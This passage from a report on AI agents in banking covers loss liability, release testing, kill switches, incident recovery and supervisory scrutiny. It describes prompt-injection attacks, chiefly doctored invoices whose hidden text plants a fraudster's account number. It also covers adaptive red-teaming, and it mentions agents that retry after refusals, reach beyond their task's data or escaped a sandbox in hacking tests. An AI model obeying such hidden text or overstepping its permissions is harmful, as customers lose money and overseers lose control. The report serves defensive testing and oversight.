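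An examiner could therefore reasonably ask how a bank would notice a sudden rise in agent activity, and whether it could block one company's agents without locking out the customers who use them. But the framework does not bind banks. Morrison Foerster's summary also mentions no duty to admit or block outside agents, and no rule on who pays when an agent makes a mistake.

### Who bears a loss

US law is clearest on theft. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a consumer whose password is stolen loses at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of discovering the theft, and generally at most $500 if they tell it later. They can lose more if they fail to report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it. The bank bears the rest of the loss. The same rules should apply whether the thief or an agent entered the password.

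If a customer gives their login to another person, however, the Act treats that person's transfers as authorised until the customer tells the bank that they no longer are. The customer bears the loss even if the person takes more than agreed, for example when a relative borrows a card to buy groceries and also buys a television.

It is debatable whether this rule covers AI agents. Software is not a legal person, but the company that runs it is, and a bank could argue that the customer gave the login to that company. The customer would then bear the loss if the agent misread a bill. Prompt injection makes the question harder, because the customer can argue that the attacker started the transfer without authority, while the bank can argue that the customer's own agent started it.

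In the EU, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment promptly, but the customer bears the loss if they failed to protect their login details through gross negligence. Giving a password to a well-known AI assistant may or may not count as gross negligence. The rules are clearer for licensed payment firms, which have a legal right to start payments at the customer's request and must identify themselves to the bank. If such a payment is unauthorised, the bank refunds the customer first and can recover the money from the firm if the firm was responsible. These rules for licensed firms don't cover an AI agent that logs in as the customer.

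Albu reports that US officials believe the law may need clarifying on how customers authorise autonomous systems and who is liable when something goes wrong. In the meantime, regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions. Bank of America is working with agent developers on liability rules that could settle which company pays. Such an agreement can't reduce the customer's legal protection, and a small developer's promise to pay is worth little if it can't afford the losses.

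Applying any of these rules also requires evidence. If Anna's agent used her password, the bank can prove only that someone logged in correctly and requested a €3,800 payment. A signed permission for €400 would show that the agent had exceeded its authority and that the bank should have refused the payment.

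## Testing before release, and stopping and recovering after a failure

A bank can install every control described so far without knowing whether they work together. Testing before release finds some weaknesses before customers depend on the system, but no test finds them all, so staff also need a practised way to stop the system, resolve the tasks it left unfinished and restore it.

### The release test

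The test begins with a list of harmful outcomes, each precise enough for ordinary code to check. One example is a payment order containing an account number that came only from an invoice, which a program can look for by inspecting every order after every run. A requirement that "the assistant behaves safely" is too vague to check this way. For the payments assistant, the list would also include a bill split to get under the €500 limit, and a reply containing another customer's data or an outside link.

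The bank sets a pass mark for each outcome before it sees any results, because a team facing a launch date tends to accept its own results. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) gives similar advice in its June 2026 draft guidance, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, but accepts that setting thresholds in advance may be harder for agents.

Next, the bank tests the whole system, including the model, the filters, the tools, the permissions, the program that prepares payments and the screen the customer sees. The FSB notes that testers of an agent have to judge whether its steps were appropriate as well as whether it reached its goal. For example, an assistant fails if it searches another customer's records before paying the right bill.

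Some faults exist only in the connections between an AI system's parts. Brauchler (2026), in *AI Security in Financial Services*, describes interfaces that show a reviewer one action while the model performs another. Brauchler's employer, NCC Group, sells security testing, but a test of the model alone clearly couldn't reveal that fault. Brauchler also finds supposedly sandboxed AI systems that still hold credentials for internal applications. The test copy should therefore have the same code and the same kinds of permission as the real assistant, but use invented customers and have no route to live systems. Testers should check for themselves that no such route exists, because a connection that everyone believed was closed led to the break-ins during Anthropic's hacking tests.

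Testers should also switch off controls one at a time. If a filter removes every doctored invoice, the test never reaches the payment rule behind it, and nobody learns whether that rule works.

Some testers must be free to revise an attack after each failure, since defences that stop fixed attacks often fail against adapted ones. These testers should not be the people who built the assistant. Brauchler recommends "white-box" tests, in which the testers know the design. An outside attacker usually knows less, but testers who must first work out the design have less time to attack the system. The bank should record how long the testers had, how many attempts they made and what they could see, because finding no successful attack in two hours is weak evidence that the assistant is secure.

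Testers should repeat each attempt because a language model can respond differently to the same input. If an attack using a doctored invoice succeeds one time in five, a single run has an 80% chance of missing the problem, while ten runs have about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰). Small changes in the wording of a request can also change the output a great deal, so testers should vary the customer's words as well as the attacker's.

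The same test has to include ordinary requests, or the bank could end up with a guard like the one that blocked nearly everything on FinVault's simulated finance tasks. The bank should also compare the new system with whatever it replaces. The FSB describes a large international bank that built a machine-learning model for its trading business and expected it to beat the existing non-AI model. The new model did not do so consistently, and its training data did not represent the data it would receive in use. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one. For the payments assistant, the bank should compare it with the ordinary payment screen. If customers spend as long correcting the assistant's drafts as they would typing a payment, the bank has taken on risk without saving them time.

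Finally, after any change to the model, the data or the tools, the bank reruns every attack that has ever worked. These attacks become less informative over time because developers have fixed the weaknesses they exploited, so testers who adapt their attacks to the system's defences should also test any new model or tool. A smaller change, such as a new fee schedule, needs only the saved attacks.

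### What zero successes prove

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts at an attack and none succeeds. The true attack success rate may still be above zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still plausible is the one that would produce such a clean run 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

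At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as about 1%, which would mean about 100 successes in 10,000 similar attempts. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

| Attempts, none successful | Highest plausible rate (95% confidence) | Successes that rate would give in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | About 300 |
| 300 | 1% | About 100 |
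| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 1 |

A team can easily overstate its result without lying if it counts repeated attempts as independent. Three hundred attempts might be 30 attack texts run ten times each. If each text either always works or never does, the repeats add no information and the bank has only 30 independent attempts, so the bound is about 9.5%. The repeats are still worth running because nobody knows beforehand which attacks work only some of the time, but they don't replace new texts.

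A team may also keep testing until it gets a clean run. With a true rate of 1%, a run of 300 attempts is clean about 5% of the time. If the team makes a trivial change after each failed run and retests, it has about a 40% chance of at least one clean run in ten (1 − 0.951¹⁰). An honest report therefore includes the failed runs and what the team changed after each.

### Why the bound may fail against a real attacker

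The calculation assumes that future attempts will resemble the ones in the test, which is reasonable for accidents. If the assistant prepares no wrong payments in 3,000 test requests drawn at random from what customers actually ask, the bank has good evidence that mistakes will be rare next month, as long as the system and customers' habits stay the same.

Attackers do not choose texts at random. Suppose 1% of the texts that testers might have tried would work. An attacker who finds one of them can send it to 10,000 customers, and if it works every time, the attacker succeeds 10,000 times instead of the 100 expected from random choice. An attacker may also think of a kind of text that no tester considered, and testers learn nothing about that from the 300 failures. In the experiments on email assistants described earlier, simple false claims of authority almost never worked against one model,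 but revised attacks nearly always did.

For testers who adapt, a better measure is the number of harmful outcomes they can cause within a stated budget. If they spend a day on each of 40 scenarios and cause none, the sample size is 40, however many attempts they made. The same formula gives a bound of about 7%, which applies only to similar scenarios and to attackers with similar skill and time.

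The bank should therefore use these tests mainly to find faults, and rely on limits to contain the damage from faults it hasn't found. The cap on the assistant's total daily payments limits the loss whether the attack works 1% of the time or always.

### Signals that something is wrong

Once the assistant is in use, the bank needs signals that point to a cause as well as to a problem.

| Failure | Signals | Innocent explanation to rule out |
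|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Tool calls unrelated to the customer's request; refused account numbers; blocked links in replies | A customer changed their mind halfway through |
| Model drift | Lower scores on the fixed test set; more badly formed tool calls; more customers asking for a human | A new product that prompts new questions |
| Model corruption | A changed file hash; the same wrong fact in many conversations; an error that returns after a restart | An approved update that nobody recorded |
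| Unsafe agent behaviour | Repeated attempts after a refusal; several payments for one bill; more tool calls per request | A customer who really has two similar bills |

The FSB suggests paying particular attention to which tools and data an agent uses. An agent that queries databases its task doesn't need, or opens more customer records than usual, may be drifting beyond its purpose or acting for somebody else.

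A symptom such as a wrong fee quote can have several causes, so staff should find out when the errors began, how many customers they affect and whether they persist in a new conversation. An error that disappears in a new conversation suggests an injection. If it persists for one customer, the likely source is the assistant's memory, and if many customers see it, a shared document. Errors that began on the day of a model update suggest drift. These are only first guesses, but staff can use them to decide which component to isolate.

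Refused actions deserve as much attention as completed ones. When the payment rule rejects a false account number, the customer loses nothing, but the refusal shows that somebody is attacking. The team may overlook the attack if it counts the refusal only as a success.

The FSB recommends that the people who monitor a system after launch not be those who designed it. Designers have a motive to dismiss an odd log entry, but they still have to help because they can often explain it fastest.

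### Who may stop the system

The FSB describes meaningful oversight as having the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Incentive is the easiest of the three to neglect. An employee who expects a reprimand for stopping a system unnecessarily will wait for more evidence before intervening.

Delaying a stop usually does more harm than stopping the assistant needlessly. The assistant handles 2,000 payments a day, or about 83 an hour, so a needless one-hour stop sends about 83 customers to the ordinary payment screen. A shared fault that runs for an hour puts up to about €41,700 at risk if no total cap applies. The bank should therefore let any trained person on duty stop the assistant without asking permission, and require two people to restart it, one of them from outside the assistant's team.

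Software can stop the assistant faster than a person can. An operational resilience group's June guidance on frontier AI, which Simmonds (2026) summarises, recommends automating the first response to an incident and designing agents to "fail safely". But attackers could trigger an automatic stop deliberately. If five refused account numbers within ten minutes shut the assistant down for everyone, one customer with five doctored invoices could cause a shutdown every day. A safer rule first suspends the assistant for the account that triggered the refusals and stops it for everyone only when unrelated accounts show the same pattern.

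### What a stop must cut off

A button that merely closes the chat window leaves most of the danger in place. The stop has to reach three things:

- **Model output.** The software sends the model no new requests and discards any reply or tool call still in progress. This includes background jobs, such as a nightly check for unpaid bills.
- **Credentials.** The access system cancels the assistant's login and every short-lived permission it has issued. Otherwise a task that started before the stop could still use a valid permission.
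- **Queued payments.** The payment system holds every order from the assistant that has not left the bank, including those with a future date. A payment the customer approved on Monday for Friday doesn't need the model any more, so switching off the model won't stop it.

The stop must work without the assistant's cooperation, through systems that the assistant can't change. It should also preserve the logs, the memory and the model's context, because an engineer who clears everything to be safe may destroy the only evidence of what happened.

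A partial shutdown is sometimes better than a complete one. The FSB uses "kill switch" to cover everything from complete shutdown to a gradual return to human operation. The payments assistant could have a stop for a single customer, a read-only mode and a full shutdown. Read-only mode is enough when the fault is in the payment program, but it would not have helped in the bunq test, where the harm came from the assistant's reply. If staff don't yet know the cause, they should shut the assistant down completely and restore functions as they rule causes out.

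### Carrying on without it

Customers can use the ordinary payment screen when the assistant is off, so the bank must keep that screen working and make it easy to find. Some will phone instead, and the bank needs to plan for those calls in advance. If a tenth of the assistant's 2,000 daily payments lead to a six-minute call, the calls will take 20 hours of staff time a day, the work of about three extra people.

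The fraud-scoring model is much harder to stop. Without it, the bank must either let payments through unchecked or hold them all. The bank therefore needs a substitute ready, such as the last approved version of the model, or simple rules that hold large first payments to new payees. The rules would catch less fraud and annoy more customers, but the bank could run them for a day.

If several banks cut off the same model supplier at once and switch to the same alternative, the alternative may not have enough capacity for them all. According to a foreword in the Dubai Financial Services Authority's research paper, defensive actions by individual institutions can together amplify a disruption. A manual procedure avoids dependence on a substitute supplier.

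### One incident from alarm to report

An example with the payments assistant shows how these parts work together. At 09:12 on a Tuesday, the bank updates the program that prepares payments. The team considers the change minor and doesn't rerun the release test. The update accidentally turns off the rule that rejects account numbers found only in invoices.

A fraudster has been emailing doctored invoices to customers of a local heating company. Each is for €380, the usual price of a boiler service. The printed page shows the company's real account, but hidden text gives the model a different one. The fraudster opened this second account under a name nearly identical to the company's, so the bank's check on payee names produces only a mild warning, which several customers dismiss.

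The alarm comes at 10:05, when the bank's software refuses a payment because it would take the day's total to one account above €2,000. Five payments of €380 have already gone to that account, and this is the sixth. The duty officer sees that the six payments come from unrelated customers who have never used this account before. The account is in the name of a company that all six have paid through a different account.

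**Halt.** The officer doesn't yet know whether the model, its data or the program caused the failure, and orders a full stop at 10:09. The model stops producing output, the access system cancels the assistant's credentials, and the payment system holds its queue.

**Reconciliation.** The assistant has prepared 80 payments since the update. Staff sort them by how far each had got.

| State at 10:09 | Orders | With the false account | What staff do |
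|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the customer's tap | 24 | 4 | Cancel them all and ask customers to use the ordinary screen |
| Approved but not sent | 10 | 1 | Compare each with its invoice, release nine and cancel one |
| Sent, with no confirmation | 3 | 1 | Look up each reference in the payment system before resending anything |
| Sent and confirmed | 43 | 4 | Compare each with its invoice and ask the receiving bank to return the false ones |
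| Total | 80 | 10 | |

The three unconfirmed payments need the most care, because if staff assume they failed and resend them, some customers will pay twice. The look-up shows that two arrived, including the one to the fraudster, and one did not. Staff resend the missing payment after checking with the customer. The fraudster has therefore received five payments, totalling €1,900.

Staff compare the orders with the original invoices and the payment system's records, not with the assistant's account of what it did. The Dubai paper's chapter on recovery likewise covers completing unfinished work and reconciling outcomes. The paper's foreword defines the aim as "trusted recovery", meaning the restoration of critical operations with confidence in identities, systems, data and transaction records. By that standard, getting the assistant back online at 10:15 would not in itself have meant that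 the bank had recovered.

**Rollback.** An engineer compares the new program with the old one and finds the missing rule. The bank restores the previous version and its matching settings, and deletes the notes the assistant saved from the doctored invoices. Restoring an older language model would not have helped, and blocking only the fraudster's account would not have stopped another fraudster from doing the same.

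Before the assistant restarts, testers run the ordinary requests and the ten doctored invoices through the restored system and confirm that it rejects all ten invoices. The assistant returns in read-only mode that afternoon. The next day it can prepare payments again for a small group of customers, then for everyone.

In the three days before the update, the rule had refused the same account number 14 times. This earlier warning was in the logs, but nobody had looked because no customer had lost money.

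**Redress.** The bank contacts the five customers who paid the fraudster and refunds them the same day, without waiting to recover the money. Whether the payments were legally authorised could be disputed, since the customers approved them, but the bank's own software supplied the wrong number, and a dispute over €1,900 would cost more than the refund. The bank also tells these customers that the heating company's bill is still unpaid, and covers any late fee. It calls the customers whose payments it stopped too, including those behind the 14 refusals, because they still have a doctored invoice in their email and might open it with another bank's assistant.

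**Reporting.** Under DORA, a bank must send its supervisor a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. Five wrong payments probably fall below the thresholds for a major incident, but the bank can't know at 10:09 that there are only five. It should count the time from the alarm and record why it did or didn't report. If the hidden text had also caused the assistant to reveal personal data, data protection law could require a separate notice. The FSB also encourages institutions to securely share information about incidents and near misses. Sharing would help other banks here, since the fraudster can send the same invoices to their customers.

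The bank then adds the doctored invoices to its test set and changes its retesting policy. Running the quick test set that morning would have taken minutes and shown that the rule was missing.

### What supervisors ask

US examiners had begun asking about much of this by the summer. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus of every routine* (Tolomia, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now discuss AI in every routine review. Examiners ask what technical limits a bank has placed on its models, whether it has a kill switch, which people or roles can step in, and whether it has written backup plans. They also ask how the bank would separate itself from a supplier whose system had been compromised, and whether AI tools use information without permission. The agencies had not required any specific practice and were mainly gathering facts.

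Scrutiny had increased by the autumn. In October, Reuters reported that three US regulators were questioning banks about advanced models (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*). Their questions included whether banks use Chinese-developed technology, use agents in cyber defence, and can control increasingly autonomous systems. CFi.CN's *监管加紧围堵AI自主代理风险 银行金融稳定承压* (2026), a Chinese news item on the same scrutiny, adds questions about how banks approve an agent's actions, audit its decisions and shut it down quickly.

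Anand and colleagues reported that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. Supervisors feared that AI could seriously disrupt financial markets sooner than they had expected, and an executive at a large European bank worried about major damage within six months. All these accounts rely on unnamed sources, and the six-month timeframe is one executive's fear rather than a forecast. The reporting on the questions is more reliable, because the two Reuters reports largely agree and the OCC's November framework covers similar topics.

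On 3 December, Clancy (2026), in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, reported calls for authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by big technology companies. According to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026), the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, and the Bank of England had each already published a report on the risks AI models pose to financial institutions.

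Much of this concern is about criminals who use AI to attack banks, and faster patching would not have stopped the doctored invoices. But a bank that can restore trustworthy payment records after a hack can use the same skills after its own assistant fails. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) at the International Monetary Fund similarly call for controls that limit the "blast radius" of a breach and for robust response and recovery. A cap on payments to one account limits the damage from a faulty assistant, just as dividing a network limits the damage from an intrusion.

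Officials differ more over human approval. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB suggested overall accountability mattered more than a human in the loop. In its final guidance in October, the FSB nevertheless called for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses, with clear triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The two positions are compatible if a named person is accountable for everything the agent does but approves only the actions that meet a trigger, such as a first payment to a new account.

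The FSB also dropped its June draft's suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". It warned instead that agents don't reason as people do and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. The change was sensible because a manager who has watched a clerk handle 500 payments well can guess how the clerk will handle an unusual one, but the same record is a poor guide to how an agent will handle an unfamiliar request.

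### Evidence and policies on paper

A policy records what the bank intends to do. An examiner or auditor also needs to see that the bank did it, on which version of the system, and with what result.

| What the bank claims | Only a policy on paper | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "We can stop the assistant" | A procedure that mentions a kill switch | A dated drill with the time from the order to the last tool call, and proof that the old credentials no longer worked |
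| "Staff have authority to stop it" | A job title in a responsibility chart | A drill in which the person on the night shift stopped it without calling a manager |
| "It resists prompt injection" | The supplier's assurance | The bank's own results, with the version, number of attempts, testers' budget and failures |
| "We can work without it" | A continuity plan | A day on which staff did the work by hand, with the backlog at the end |
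| "We can leave the supplier" | An exit clause in the contract | A trial of the substitute on the bank's own test set |
| "We can recover" | A backup schedule | A restored copy whose payments staff matched to independent records |

A bank can have evidence that each control works and still miss a gap between them. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that the FCA encourages firms to consider whether their cyber controls work as a connected system instead of separate processes. In the heating company case, one team could have shown that its payment rule passed every test last month, and another that its software updates followed procedure. Only a test of the updated assistant would have shown that the rule was gone.

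Brauchler recommends keeping records of each decision's inputs, outputs, policy checks, approvals and final actions. An auditor can test this quickly by picking a payment from several months ago and asking the bank to reconstruct it from its logs. If staff can find only the payment and a policy on record-keeping, the bank can't show how the assistant reached its decision.

A record of drills can be more convincing if it includes failures. For example, a bank's first shutdown drill might take 40 minutes because nobody on duty can cancel the AI system's credentials, and its second might take three minutes after the bank changes who has access. An examiner can learn more from those two results than from a file of drills that all passed, because they show that the first drill was hard enough to expose a fault and that the bank fixed it.
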